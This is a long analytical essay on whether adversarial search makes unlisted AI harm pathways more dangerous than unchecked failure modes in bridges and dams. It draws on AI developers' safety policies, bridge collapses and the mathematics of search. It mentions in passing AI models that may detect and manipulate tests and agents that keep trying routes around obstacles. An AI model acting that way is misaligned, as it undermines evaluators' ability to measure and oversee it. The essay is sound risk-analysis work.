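# Whether adversarial search makes unmodeled AI harm pathways worse than unmodeled structural failure modes

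## Safety factors, capability buffers and the claim about search

A safety factor is the ratio of the load a structure can bear before it fails in a particular way to the load its designers expect in service. Engineers use these ratios to design bridges, boilers and aircraft with a known margin against failure. Companies that build advanced AI models do something similar. In published safety policies, they name abilities they would consider dangerous, such as helping a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and commit to acting while a model is still some way short of them. A capability buffer is the distance between the level at which a developer acts and the level it judges dangerous.

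Nobody can size a safety factor or a capability buffer for a danger that nobody has thought of, but the buffer may protect less against such a danger because somebody may be searching for it. Wind or traffic generally exposes an overlooked weakness in a bridge by accident. Users of an AI model deliberately look for what they can make it do, some of them with bad intentions. Researchers keep publishing techniques for getting more out of existing models, and a model working on its own may try one route after another until something works. The argument is hard to settle, because people also search for dangers in order to remove them, and a bridge that stands for fifty years has many chances to fail by accident.

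### One factor for one way of failing

Suppose designers expect a steel column to carry 150 kilonewtons, and it yields (deforms permanently) at 300. The safety factor against yielding is 300 / 150 = 2, so the load would have to double before the column yielded.

Yielding is one failure mode, or physical way the column can fail. A slender column can also buckle, bowing suddenly sideways, possibly at a quite different load. If buckling begins at 180 kilonewtons, the factor against buckling is 180 / 150 = 1.2. A stronger grade of steel would raise the factor against yielding but not the factor against buckling, because a slender column's buckling load depends on its stiffness and shape. If nobody has considered whether the column might oscillate in a steady crosswind, it has no factor for that failure mode.

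As the philosopher Hansson explains in *Safe Design* (2006), a safety factor typically guards against one mechanism, so a component may need one factor for permanent deformation and another for fatigue, the cracking caused by repeated loading. The term dates back at least to an 1858 manual of mechanics, and in the following decade a German railway engineer recommended a factor of 2 for tension. Some safety margins add a fixed amount instead of multiplying, such as the minimum distance between aircraft in flight.

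Toxicology's safety factor of 100 dates from 1954, when, according to Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing a dose that did no harm to experimental animals by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for people. Toxicologists now usually explain the 100 as a factor of ten for the difference between animals and humans, multiplied by a factor of ten for the differences among humans. Each factor allows for a difference that toxicologists have identified. There is no separate factor for effects that the animal studies never looked for, although the much smaller dose will probably help protect against those too.

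Hansson writes that safety factors compensate both for variability, such as differences in loads and in the strength of steel, and for the limits of human knowledge, including the possibility that the engineers' theory is wrong. Probability theory seems suited to variability, but tests of a material often cannot distinguish between two statistical distributions that agree in the middle and diverge widely at the extremes, where failures occur. Errors of theory are an even worse problem because, as Hansson remarks, it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself mistaken.

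His list of what engineers expect a safety factor to compensate for includes heavier loads than foreseen, poorer materials than foreseen, imperfect theory of the failure mechanism, human error, and "possibly unknown failure mechanisms". The last entry does not fit the column well, because no engineer can compute a ratio for a mechanism that nobody has thought of. However, steel added to guard against a known mechanism may also help against an unknown one. This can be called incidental protection, meaning protection that a margin sized for one danger happens to give against another. It may help a good deal or not at all. The usual example of a margin that did not help is the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which twisted itself apart in the wind in 1940. Engineers can reasonably disagree about whether to count on incidental protection.

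### From loads to capabilities

A threat model is the AI counterpart of a checked failure mode. It is a written account of who could cause a given harm with an AI system, by what steps and with which capabilities. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes its commitments on catastrophic risks in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 2.0 (2024) treats a threat model as a combination of actors, attack pathways, bottleneck capabilities and the type of harm. The steps in a threat model form a harm pathway, the sequence that leads from what a model can do to somebody getting hurt. A pathway or failure mode is unmodeled if the people who sized the margin never listed or assessed it, even if someone else has thought of it.

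Unlike a column's strength, a model's measured ability depends on who tests it. The same model will do better if testers write better prompts, connect it to software tools, allow it more computation per question or train it a little further. This work is called elicitation, and testers who do it poorly will report that a model is further from danger than it is. A capability buffer therefore has to allow for measurement errors as well as growth in the model's ability.

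A capability buffer sometimes compensates for weak testing. In a LessWrong comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team conceded that the company's testing had involved significant under-elicitation. The commenter added that the model was far enough below the thresholds that better elicitation would still have been unlikely to carry it across. The buffer in this case applied to dangers for which the company had set a threshold.

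Buffers are easy to confuse with safeguards. A safeguard, such as refusal training or output filtering, stops people from using a dangerous ability that the model has. A buffer determines how close a model can come to a threshold before the developer acts, often by putting safeguards in place.

### A number, and then no number

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its policy in September of that year. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories, and made some allowance for elicitation in the definitions. A model reached the third level if it already had the relevant dangerous abilities, or if further work after the main training would bring them out for less than 1% of the training cost. This allowance covered only the best elicitation techniques the company knew of at the time, not techniques invented later.

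The first version also tied testing to effective compute, which counts both the raw computation spent on training and the algorithmic improvements that make that computation more effective. Anthropic would evaluate a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute and also every three months. A critic quotes this rule on the Effective Altruism Forum under *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also records a sixfold buffer in that first version. If both figures are put on one scale, a model that passes its evaluation at exactly one-sixth of the dangerous level can grow fourfold before the next evaluation is due and still be below that level by a factor of 1.5 (6 / 4).

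This closely resembles a safety factor, though less closely than the arithmetic suggests. The column's safety factor is a ratio of two loads. Effective compute doesn't cause harm directly. It is a proxy for capability, and how much capability a sixfold increase adds has to be estimated for each kind of harm.

Anthropic evidently came to a similar view. It dropped the sixfold figure in version 2.0, in October 2024, saying the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer. It kept the fourfold figure in a different role, as a trigger for a full assessment whenever effective compute had increased fourfold or six months of better elicitation methods had accumulated. This rule determines when the company assesses a model, but doesn't specify how far from danger the model has to be.

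Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement that staff show a model was unlikely to reach any threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant within reach of a moderately resourced group, without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. Anthropic said that it included headroom in case somebody modified the model through the company's own fine-tuning products, or stole it, in the months after the test, but admitted that these effects were very difficult to estimate. For the automation of AI research, it set an earlier checkpoint, which is also a buffer but is measured in task difficulty. If a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, the company would treat the real threshold as out of reach.

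One clause of version 2.0 partly addressed unmodeled threats. Staff also had to make a compelling case that they had evaluated every threat model that carried substantial risk. This required them to argue that their list was complete, but it added no safety margin in case that argument was wrong.

Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, contains no numerical buffer. Anthropic sets out four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key domains. For each, the company describes its own plans and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do, which is mostly to make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it cannot currently specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed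 a threshold. It is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining how it chose its threat models and how much risk remains after safeguards. It concedes that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible for automated research, but sets none.

Two caveats in the same document are relevant to search. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its standard for known chemical and biological weapons but does not guarantee it, because of "continually adaptive attackers". It is equally cautious about misaligned systems, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

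The list of dangers changed along with the margin. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, that the February 2026 rewrite added high-stakes sabotage as a category and removed radiological and nuclear risks. It also removed references to cyber operations, which had been under assessment but never had a formal threshold. Anthropic did not explain the removals in the policy, and they drew far less attention than the same rewrite's removal of the implied promise to pause development when risks were too high. A danger that a company assessed and then took off its list is not strictly unmodeled, but the list on which the margin rests can shrink as well as grow.

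### The European margin

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a safety margin in an industry-wide code of practice. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can voluntarily sign the code as a way of meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the duties the chapter addresses.

Under the chapter, signatories first identify "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. They compile candidates from several broad types of risk, work out which could stem from the model, and add a set that the chapter specifies for everyone. Under Measure 4.1, the signatory then normally defines tiers of model capability for each identified risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. The signatory compares the model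 with these criteria, "incorporating a safety margin", and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Measure 4.1 requires the margin to be appropriate to the risk but gives no figure for it. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the source of the risk (a model may improve after the assessment), the assessment (testers may not have elicited the model's full capabilities) and the safeguards (somebody may get round them). A provider must detail its margins in a report to the EU's AI Office before it puts the model on the market.

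The unit of all this is the identified risk. A signatory who overlooks a risk at the start has no tier for it and so nothing to attach a margin to. There is a more generous reading. In the chapter's glossary "assessment" includes the identification of risks, so an incomplete list is arguably one of the limitations that the margin must allow for, and the decision covers the overall risk as well as each item. On that reading a careful signatory would leave something extra for whatever it had missed. Measure 4.1 gives no hint of how much, and the examples it offers are all shortfalls in dealing with a known risk. (Signatories must also do some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which is a way of lengthening the list.)

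### What twelve companies have written down

Anthropic's policy might be unusual. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI compared the policies of all twelve companies, including Anthropic, that had published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. They scored each company on 65 criteria, from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). The criteria came from a proposal that adapts risk management from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. Two researchers divided the criteria between them and did the scoring, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

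Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The most relevant criterion here is whether a company commits to a process for finding risk domains that are not on its list. All twelve scored between 0% and 10% on it. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave) might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned possible tests for "emerging risks". None of the twelve explicitly aimed to discover categories of risk that nobody had identified before.

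OpenAI and Google DeepMind fit the pattern. They had the two highest scores for coverage of known risks, 63% and 43%. OpenAI divided the danger from autonomous models into several categories that it tracked, and Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four domains the researchers looked for: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. OpenAI also published its criteria for listing a risk, which include that the risk be plausible and measurable. These criteria are reasonable, but they can only be applied to risks that someone has already proposed.

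The results on how companies watch for new risks after release were less uniform. Meta and Cohere each scored 50% for internal processes. Meta scored 75% for feeding what it finds back into its risk models, although its process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from end to end.

These scores measure written commitments, and practice may be better or worse. Anthropic, for example, got no credit for the open-ended red-teaming it described in a 2022 research publication, because the researchers counted only the framework itself. They judged whether a process appears in the text, not its quality. SaferAI had also helped to write one of the twelve documents, G42's. Some of the documents have since changed, and Anthropic has replaced the version of its policy used in the study (version 2.2, from May 2025). The study is therefore good evidence of where companies' written frameworks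 apply safety margins, but much weaker evidence of how hard their staff look for dangers that are not on the list.

### The claim in four premises

The claim that search makes the AI case worse rests on four premises.

1. Engineers and AI developers both size their margins on dangers they have listed.
2. Structures meet their unlisted failure modes by chance, whereas people or AI systems seek out unlisted harm pathways.
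3. Searching makes the harm likelier, or brings it forward.
4. Nothing on the AI side offsets this.

The premise about lists holds up well for the written margins, but incidental protection remains an open question. If spare steel regularly helps against failure modes that no engineer checked, while an early response to one AI threat does little against another, then the AI case is already worse before any adversarial search begins.

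A chance encounter happens when ordinary exposure supplies the conditions for a failure without anyone looking for them. Adversarial search means deliberately trying conditions and using each result to choose the next trial. The searcher need not intend harm. A researcher who tunes prompts to raise a model's mathematics score is searching in this sense, and so is a model that keeps trying ways around an obstacle in its task.

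Structures face some of this behaviour too. Hansson cites drivers who, given better brakes, drove faster or braked later. He also asks whether safe design should cover malevolent use by criminals or terrorists, and notes that people misuse bridges in many ways that bridge builders have not traditionally considered their responsibility. Structural engineering may appear free of adversarial search partly because engineers treat it as someone else's responsibility. If so, it differs from AI in degree, though the difference could still be very large.

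Adversarial search does not always find harm pathways more effectively than chance. It has an advantage when attempts take little effort and each failure helps the searcher choose what to try next. A searcher whose failures all look alike learns little from them and may do no better than chance, which can also expose a weakness given enough time, as when a bridge stands in the weather for decades. Search can also make a harm happen earlier without making it more likely. If ordinary use would have exposed the pathway within a year anyway, the defenders lose some months. The searcher causes a harm that would not otherwise have happened when ordinary use would never have exposed the pathway.

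Defenders search too, and a provider can restrict or withdraw a model far more easily than a city can take a bridge out of use. Whether this is enough to offset adversarial search depends on who finds an unlisted pathway first and how quickly they can act on it. The answer may well differ between a model that runs only on its developer's servers and one whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

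## How structures meet failure modes nobody checked

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on July 1, 1940, and collapsed into Puget Sound on November 7 in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Nobody had tried to bring it down, so its collapse gives some idea of what chance alone can do to a structure, and of how much a safety margin helps when engineers sized it for a different danger.

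### Tacoma Narrows

The first design, by state highway engineer Clark Eldridge, had a stiffening truss 25 feet deep along the deck. According to the state transportation department's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, the federal agency that was to pay 45% of the cost made the state hire a more prominent consultant, Leon Moisseiff of New York. Moisseiff replaced the truss with solid girders 8 feet deep and said his changes would cut the estimated cost from $11 million to $7 million. He was applying deflection theory, which treated wind as a sideways push and held that the weight of a suspension bridge's deck and cables steadies it enough to make a deep truss unnecessary.

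The new design was slender. The depth of its girders was 1/350 of the main span's length, compared with 1/168 at the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also narrow, with a width 1/72 of the span, compared with 1/47 at the Golden Gate, because traffic forecasts justified only two lanes.

The bridge still had a large margin of strength against a steady sideways wind. An article in the engineering magazine STRUCTURE gives its design wind speed as 120 miles per hour. The force of a steady wind grows with the square of its speed, so a 42 mph wind exerts (42 / 120)², or about an eighth, of the force the designers had allowed for. *Unusual Design Problems*, a paper on the replacement bridge, describes the original as "amply designed" for the direct wind forces that engineers had assumed elsewhere.

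Griggs describes the bridge's last morning in STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*. F. B. Farquharson, a University of Washington professor who had been studying the bridge's movements, was on site with a film camera. The deck was rising and falling about three feet, 38 times a minute. At around ten o'clock the motion slowed to 12 cycles a minute and the deck began to twist, tilting 45 degrees one way and then the other. A little over an hour later, most of the main span dropped into the water. The three people who had been on the bridge in cars crawled to safety.

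Green and Unruh, in *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, and Jenkins, in *Self-oscillation* (2011), attribute the twisting of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge to feedback, in which a steady wind feeds a motion that has already begun. Physics textbooks have often called it resonance, meaning that the wind pushed in time with the bridge's natural rhythm. Both works object that the timing is wrong. According to Green and Unruh, eddies would have peeled off the deck about once a second at 42 mph, while the deck took about five seconds to complete a twist.

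Green and Unruh start from a model by the engineer Allan Larsen. Suppose the deck is already twisting slightly. Each time it passes the level position, a vortex (a whirl of low-pressure air) forms at its windward edge and drifts across at about a quarter of the wind speed, pulling the deck toward it. In a slow wind the vortex takes longer than one full twist to cross, and on balance its pull opposes the motion. In a fast wind it crosses in less than one twist, and on balance it adds energy. The dividing line is the wind speed at which the crossing takes exactly one period:

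width = (wind speed / 4) × period

critical wind speed = 4 × width / period

For a width of 39 feet and a period of 5 seconds, the critical speed is about 31 feet per second, or 21 mph. The wind on November 7 blew at twice that speed. Green and Unruh consider the model incomplete because it does not reproduce how the effect grew in stronger winds, but its critical speed agrees with wind-tunnel measurements.

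Engineers describe the same thing in terms of damping, the tendency of a motion to die away. Call the bridge's own damping *c*. Above the critical speed *U*c, the wind tunnel showed the air supplying negative damping that increased roughly in proportion to the excess speed, so that

net damping = *c* − *a*(*U* − *U*c)

where *U* is the wind speed and *a* depends on the shape of the deck. While the total is positive, a twist fades. Once it is negative, every swing is larger than the one before. If each were 10% larger, the twist would double in about seven swings, or 35 seconds.

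That expression doesn't include the strength of the steel. Stronger girders of the same shape and stiffness would have started twisting at the same wind speed, and the extra strength would only have let the twist grow a little larger before something broke. Stiffness would have helped much more, because a stiffer deck twists back and forth faster. Halving the period would have doubled the critical speed to about 42 mph, roughly the wind speed that morning, but that takes about four times the stiffness if the deck's mass stays the same. The three engineers the federal government appointed to investigate wrote more generally in 1941 that the usual criteria for rigidity against static forces "do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces".

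In the four months before the collapse, winds well above 21 mph had crossed the bridge without twisting it, and observers sometimes saw it lie motionless in winds of up to 35 mph. The federal investigators thought that a band on the north cable had slipped at mid-span, dividing the cable into two unequal lengths and setting off the twisting. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) proposes a different explanation, based on the nonlinear behavior of the structure, and cites earlier researchers who found no consensus about the sudden change to twisting. If the investigators were right, the collapse needed a slipped band as well as a strong wind. The two were probably not independent, since earlier vertical motion had at times put very high stresses on the ties at mid-span.

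Workers noticed the deck heaving before the bridge was finished, and drivers came to see "Galloping Gertie". Farquharson's team built a 1:20 model of a section of deck, engineers added tie-down cables in October, and early in November the toll authority approved his plan to streamline the girders. The bridge fell within days. People had been looking for a cure for the vertical motion they could see, but the deck failed by twisting. A few more weeks might not have saved the bridge. The investigators doubted that measures like the cables could compensate for such a flexible structure, and they had some evidence that streamlining would have made the twisting worse.

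Engineers had long known that wind could destroy suspension bridges, but the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did not model that failure mode. Wind had destroyed or badly damaged ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889, and John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge with that record in mind. According to WSDOT, leading designers by the 1930s blamed the early failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. J. K. Finch, a Columbia University professor who reviewed the old collapses four months after the one at Tacoma Narrows, concluded that these difficulties "had simply been forgotten".

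Engineers of the period valued a deep truss, like the one in Eldridge's rejected design, mainly for limiting movements caused by traffic and temperature. Engineers who have since studied his plans believe his bridge would also have withstood the wind of November 7. This protection was substantial but incidental. Moisseiff could remove the truss without breaking any rule because no rule accounted for that protection.

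Engineers then added a calculation for the failure mode they had missed, rather than a larger safety factor against the sideways push of the wind. Wind-tunnel tests guided the design of the replacement bridge, which opened in 1950 with open trusses 33 feet deep and grated slots in the roadway to let air through. ASCE, the American Society of Civil Engineers, reports no wind damage to it. According to WSDOT, the US government now requires wind-tunnel analysis for every bridge built with federal funds.

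### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a shallow suspension footbridge across the Thames, began swaying from side to side on June 10, 2000, the day it opened. The swaying did not depend on unusual weather. As many as 2,000 people were on the bridge at once that day, and its operators closed it within three days.

Henry Petroski, a civil engineer and historian at Duke University, explained the oversight in American Scientist (2004). Footbridge designers considered the downward force of footsteps, but people also push slightly sideways as they walk, left and then right, at half the frequency of their footfalls. Earlier footbridges had not responded much to this push, but the London bridge's natural sideways frequency was close to the frequency of the push. Once the deck moved, people fell into step with it to keep their balance, which made it move more.

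The account in *Self-oscillation* puts less weight on walking in step. People who try to walk straight along a swaying deck move against the sway, and in doing so they feed it. Either way the feedback resembles the one at Tacoma, with walkers in place of wind. If each walker cancels an amount *k* of the bridge's damping *c*, then *N* walkers leave

net damping = *c* − *Nk*

and the sway starts to grow when *N* exceeds *c* / *k*. Below that number a crowd produces a slight wobble. A few more people can turn it into a lurch.

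Arup, the firm that engineered the bridge, found roughly this pattern when it had increasing numbers of people walk along one span. The sway stayed small until about 160 people were walking, then built up quickly. By the same relation, ten times as much damping would raise a threshold of 160 walkers to 1,600, while stronger steel would have done almost nothing, as at Tacoma. Arup therefore installed about 90 dampers. Some work like a car's shock absorbers, and others are weights on springs that absorb the motion. The bridge reopened in February 2002 after a trial with about 2,000 people.

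A footbridge in Paris had already had the same problem. Before the Passerelle Solferino opened in 1999, its builders had 150 people dance on it to a beat chosen to reveal vibration. The bridge passed the test but swayed under pedestrians on its first day. This was probably because dancers following a beat do not adjust their steps to a moving deck as walkers do, though a crowd of 150 may also have been too small. Even a deliberate test can miss a failure mode that soon appears in public use if the test reproduces the wrong conditions.

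Petroski found still earlier examples. Protesters set the Auckland Harbour Bridge swaying in 1975, and a crowd did the same to the Golden Gate Bridge at its fiftieth-anniversary celebration in 1987. Footbridge designers generally thought the problem was peculiar to road bridges. Crowds seldom walked on road bridges, so the swaying could take decades to appear, but they were part of the normal use of a footbridge in the middle of London, where it appeared within hours.

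How soon a structure meets an unchecked failure mode by chance depends mostly on how often ordinary use supplies the trigger. It took four months at Tacoma, a short time compared with the intended life of a bridge, and happened on opening day in London. This matters for any comparison with AI because people can easily assume that such chance encounters take a long time.

### Designers who press against their own checks

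Designers use the results of earlier bridges to choose the next design, and there is a serious argument that this drives structures toward the failures nobody checks. Any such search would come from the designers' choices, because wind does not blow harder in response to how a deck moved.

The argument is that bridge designers work from a list of failure modes, each with a required safety factor, and have a strong incentive to save steel. Material that contributes to no factor on the list looks like waste, so over several generations of bridges, designers remove it while keeping every listed factor above its minimum. This reduces protection against unlisted failure modes, so when a bridge does fail, the cause is likely to be one of those.

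The best-known historical evidence comes from a 1977 study of 143 structural accidents by Paul Sibly and his doctoral supervisor, A. C. Walker. Brady, a forensic engineer, summarizes it in an article for Engineers Ireland. Sibly and Walker singled out the failures of the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and several box-girder bridges around 1970. In each case, they argued, engineers had provided the strength that accepted practice required but had unwittingly introduced "a new type of behaviour". A factor that hardly mattered in early, smaller examples of a design became decisive in larger ones.

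The Dee Bridge shows how people can mistake past success for evidence that a design is safe. It was an iron railway bridge of nearly 100 feet, the longest of its type. The government inspector opposed that type of construction. According to a historian whom Petroski quotes, he virtually admitted that he approved the bridge because so many apparently successful ones already existed. It collapsed the following year. Engineers had thought of the iron ties as a reserve of strength, but the ties were adding to the load on the beams.

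The Tay Bridge fits less well. Petroski notes that none of its spans exceeded what engineers had already built. Its designer assumed a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what the bridge may have met on the night it fell, and the president of the inquiry also called it badly constructed and badly maintained. Much of that is an ordinary mistake about a known danger, which a bigger safety factor might have covered.

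Sibly mainly studied failures that came from extending existing methods to new situations, so his examples naturally have that in common. They cannot be used to estimate how often refinement ends badly, because they leave out the many slender bridges that stood. The failures also came about 30 years apart, which Sibly and Walker offered as a point for discussion more than a serious observation. Petroski took the interval further and, in the early 1990s, named cable-stayed bridges as the most likely to fail around 2000, but none did. He then counted the two swaying footbridges as the missing failure, and in a 2006 article for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), he anticipated another around 2030. The 30-year pattern is a weak basis for forecasting if a bridge that never fell can count as a failure, and it is less convincing than the mechanism Sibly and Walker described.

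Structural optimization shows a related mechanism at laboratory scale. Suppose a designer has a fixed amount of steel for a hollow column. Making the tube wider and its wall thinner helps it resist bowing but causes the wall to wrinkle at a lower load. If the designer calculates the two buckling loads separately, they will widen the tube until the loads are equal, because any wider tube would fail earlier by wrinkling. If both buckling loads are 240 kilonewtons and the expected load is 150, the safety factor against each kind of buckling is 240 / 150 = 1.6.

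The two modes reinforce each other. Slight wrinkling makes the tube less stiff, so it bows sooner, and bowing squeezes one side harder, so that side wrinkles more. Real tubes always have small dents and bends that start this process. The column might collapse at 190 kilonewtons, giving a true factor of about 1.3. J. M. T. Thompson and G. W. Hunt warned of this effect in their 1970s paper *Dangers of Structural Optimization*. The design with the best calculated performance is often the one in which several buckling loads coincide, which can make it unusually sensitive to small defects.

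Hunt later helped to test the idea on metal. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues compressed five aluminum panels, whose shapes an optimization program had chosen, until they collapsed. Every final failure showed significant interaction between buckling modes. Five panels is a small sample, and engineers could have calculated each mode individually, but checking modes one at a time leaves out how they interact.

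Refining a design is in good part adversarial search, since the searcher need not intend harm. Moisseiff had helped design a series of increasingly slender bridges, and their success encouraged him to go further. Bridges therefore do face search, at least while they are being designed.

It would be a mistake, though, to put this on a level with somebody trying to cause a collapse.

Structural design differs from adversarial search in what the searcher learns. When a bridge stands, its designer learns that the listed checks were adequate for that bridge, but very little about how close it came to failing in some other way. When designers did get such information, they used it to make failure less likely. Several suspension bridges of the late 1930s moved alarmingly in the wind, and their engineers fitted extra cables. Someone who wanted a collapse would have tried to make the same movements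 larger.

Refinement is also slow, with years between one large bridge and the next, and it only makes a failure possible. At Tacoma, the designers removed the bridge's protection against wind, but the wind that destroyed it came by chance.

Some of this forgetting can also be avoided. In *Factors of safety*, the engineer who blogs as Dr. Drang (2025) notes that building codes often let designers skip checking a failure mode when a part's dimensions fall within set limits, because the code's writers have already done the calculation. Designers who go outside the written limits can tell that they need to check the failure mode themselves. Suspension-bridge designers in the 1930s had no such limits for wind.

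So the objection narrows the contrast between structures and AI but doesn't remove it. How much the contrast narrows also depends on what AI developers do. A company that releases each model as close to its listed thresholds as its policy permits reduces protection against unlisted harm pathways in much the same way, and it also faces people who deliberately search for those pathways.

### The Möhne dam

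People do sometimes search deliberately for ways to make a structure fail. The Möhne dam in western Germany, which went into service in 1913, is a gravity dam, a masonry wall whose weight keeps the water behind it from pushing it over or sliding it forward. Its builders sized its safety margin for the pressure of that water, and the margin was sufficient for thirty years.

During the Second World War, British planners wanted to breach the dam because its reservoir supplied the industry of the Ruhr. The thickness of its wall again gave incidental protection. It seemed to rule out a breach, because the bombs of the day fell more or less at random and had little chance of breaking through.

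Barnes Wallis, an engineer at the aircraft maker Vickers, and a group of government researchers used experiments, rather than chance, to find a way to breach a dam. From 1940 they built small models of dams, damaged them, recorded the results and changed the setup for the next trial. In 1942 they moved on to a small disused dam in Wales, where one attempt failed and a later one succeeded. They eventually found a way to breach a gravity dam with a charge that a single aircraft could carry, far smaller than Wallis had first thought necessary. On the night of May 16–17, 1943, the Royal Air Force breached the Möhne and Eder dams. The floods killed more than a thousand people, many of them foreign forced laborers.

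The water pressure had not risen, and the dam's safety factor against it was the same on the last evening as it had been for years. The wall's weight gave the dam strong incidental protection against bombs that landed at random, but much less against people who had spent two years using model tests to find the conditions in which the weight mattered least. An estimate of that protection based on the record of ordinary bombing would have been far too high.

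Time would not have exposed this weakness as it did at Tacoma and in London. Another century of floods and frost would not have produced the conditions that the British tests identified, so the search did more than hasten an inevitable collapse. Testing was cheap because a broken model costs little and its pattern of cracks suggests what to try next.

It also took a government at war, a new weapon and a specially trained squadron. Few structures attract that much effort, which is one reason engineers can usually leave such searches out of their calculations. That night the squadron also hit the Sorpe dam, an earth embankment with a concrete core, but failed to breach it.

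## Chance encounter and deliberate search compared mathematically

Suppose that each exposure, such as a day of wind on a bridge or a query to an AI model, has the same small probability *p* of supplying the conditions for a failure that nobody listed. A single exposure misses those conditions with probability 1 − *p*. If the exposures are independent, all *n* of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one chance encounter is

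1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Nobody can know *p* for a failure they have not thought of, so these numbers are only illustrative. If *p* is one in a billion, the probability of meeting the failure at least once is about 1 in 100,000 after 10,000 exposures and 63% after a billion. The second figure falls short of 100% because random exposures repeat some conditions and miss others.

A deliberate search could need far fewer trials than chance encounter would. If exactly one of a billion possible conditions triggers the failure, and each trial shows which half of the remaining conditions contains it, the searcher needs about 30 trials. Ten halvings reduce a billion conditions to about a million, and thirty reduce them to one.

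Scale and search have separate effects here. Going from 10,000 exposures to a billion made the encounter much more likely, even though nobody was searching. The searcher needed only 30 trials because the result of each trial guided the next.

AI services face both heavy use and deliberate search. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. The table shows how long a chance encounter would take on average at a billion independent exposures a day, and how many trials a searcher would need if each trial halved the remaining possibilities.

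| Probability per exposure | Average wait at a billion exposures a day | Trials needed by halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | under a second | 4 |
| 1 in a million | about a minute and a half | 20 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 day | 30 |
| 1 in a million billion | about 2,700 years | 50 |

The average wait for a chance encounter grows in proportion to 1/*p*, whereas the number of halvings a search needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. Search therefore adds very little when *p* is large. If one exposure in ten triggers the failure, there is a 90% probability that it will occur within 22 exposures, a number any busy service or bridge reaches quickly. On the Millennium Bridge, an ordinary crowd was enough to trigger the failure. Even if *p* were one in a billion, someone who found the trigger in an hour would have found it only about a day before ordinary use did. Search makes an enormous difference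 in the last row, where chance would probably never have produced the failure while anyone was still using the model.

Real exposures are seldom independent. A bridge may meet much the same weather for months, and many users ask a model nearly the same thing. Repeated conditions test nothing new, so a billion queries may amount to far fewer independent ones, and a chance encounter will take longer than the table suggests. Ordinary use may also never supply the trigger. In that case *p* is zero, and so is the formula's result, however large *n* becomes.

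### The value of feedback

It is generous to assume that each try rules out half the remaining possibilities. Without feedback from wrong tries, deliberate search only halves the average number of tries needed. For example, a combination lock with nine dials of ten digits has a billion settings, and an ordinary lock responds the same way to every wrong one. Someone working through the settings in order would need half a billion tries on average, while someone spinning the dials at random would need a billion.

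Now suppose each dial clicks when it reaches its own correct digit. The searcher can solve the dials one at a time, with at most ten tries each, so 90 tries are always enough. The lock has as many possible settings as before, but it is now easy to open because a failed attempt shows which digits were right.

Most feedback is less informative than a click. If each trial rules out a fraction *f* of the remaining possibilities, the number of trials needed to get from 1/*p* possibilities down to one is

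ln(1/*p*) / −ln(1 − *f*)

With *p* at one in a billion and *f* at 1%, the search takes about 2,100 trials. If each trial rules out only a millionth of what remains, it takes about 21 million, still far fewer than half a billion. Even poor feedback can make a search practical, provided that each trial takes few resources.

The time each trial takes matters just as much. Running 2,100 trials takes 35 minutes at one second each but 40 years at one week each, and by then the bridge or the AI model may no longer be in service. The British researchers who worked out how to breach the Möhne dam broke small model dams to save time. A harm pathway can include both fast and slow trials, since a user can rephrase a prompt in seconds but may need weeks to find out whether a laboratory procedure works. The slow steps then limit the speed of the search, unless the AI model can predict their results.

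Background knowledge can narrow a search before the first trial. A searcher who can rule out 999 of every 1,000 conditions in advance saves about ten trials if each trial halves the remaining possibilities. If failed trials give no clues, the same knowledge reduces the number of tries needed from half a billion to half a million. This is one reason to expect an expert to find a pathway that thousands of casual users have missed.

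The chance of discovery also grows with the number of searchers. If each of 300 independent searchers has a 1% chance of finding the pathway, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

### Random and chosen disturbances

Classifiers are programs that sort inputs such as images into categories. Research on them has produced a mathematical result about how much larger a safety margin looks when disturbances are random than when somebody chooses them.

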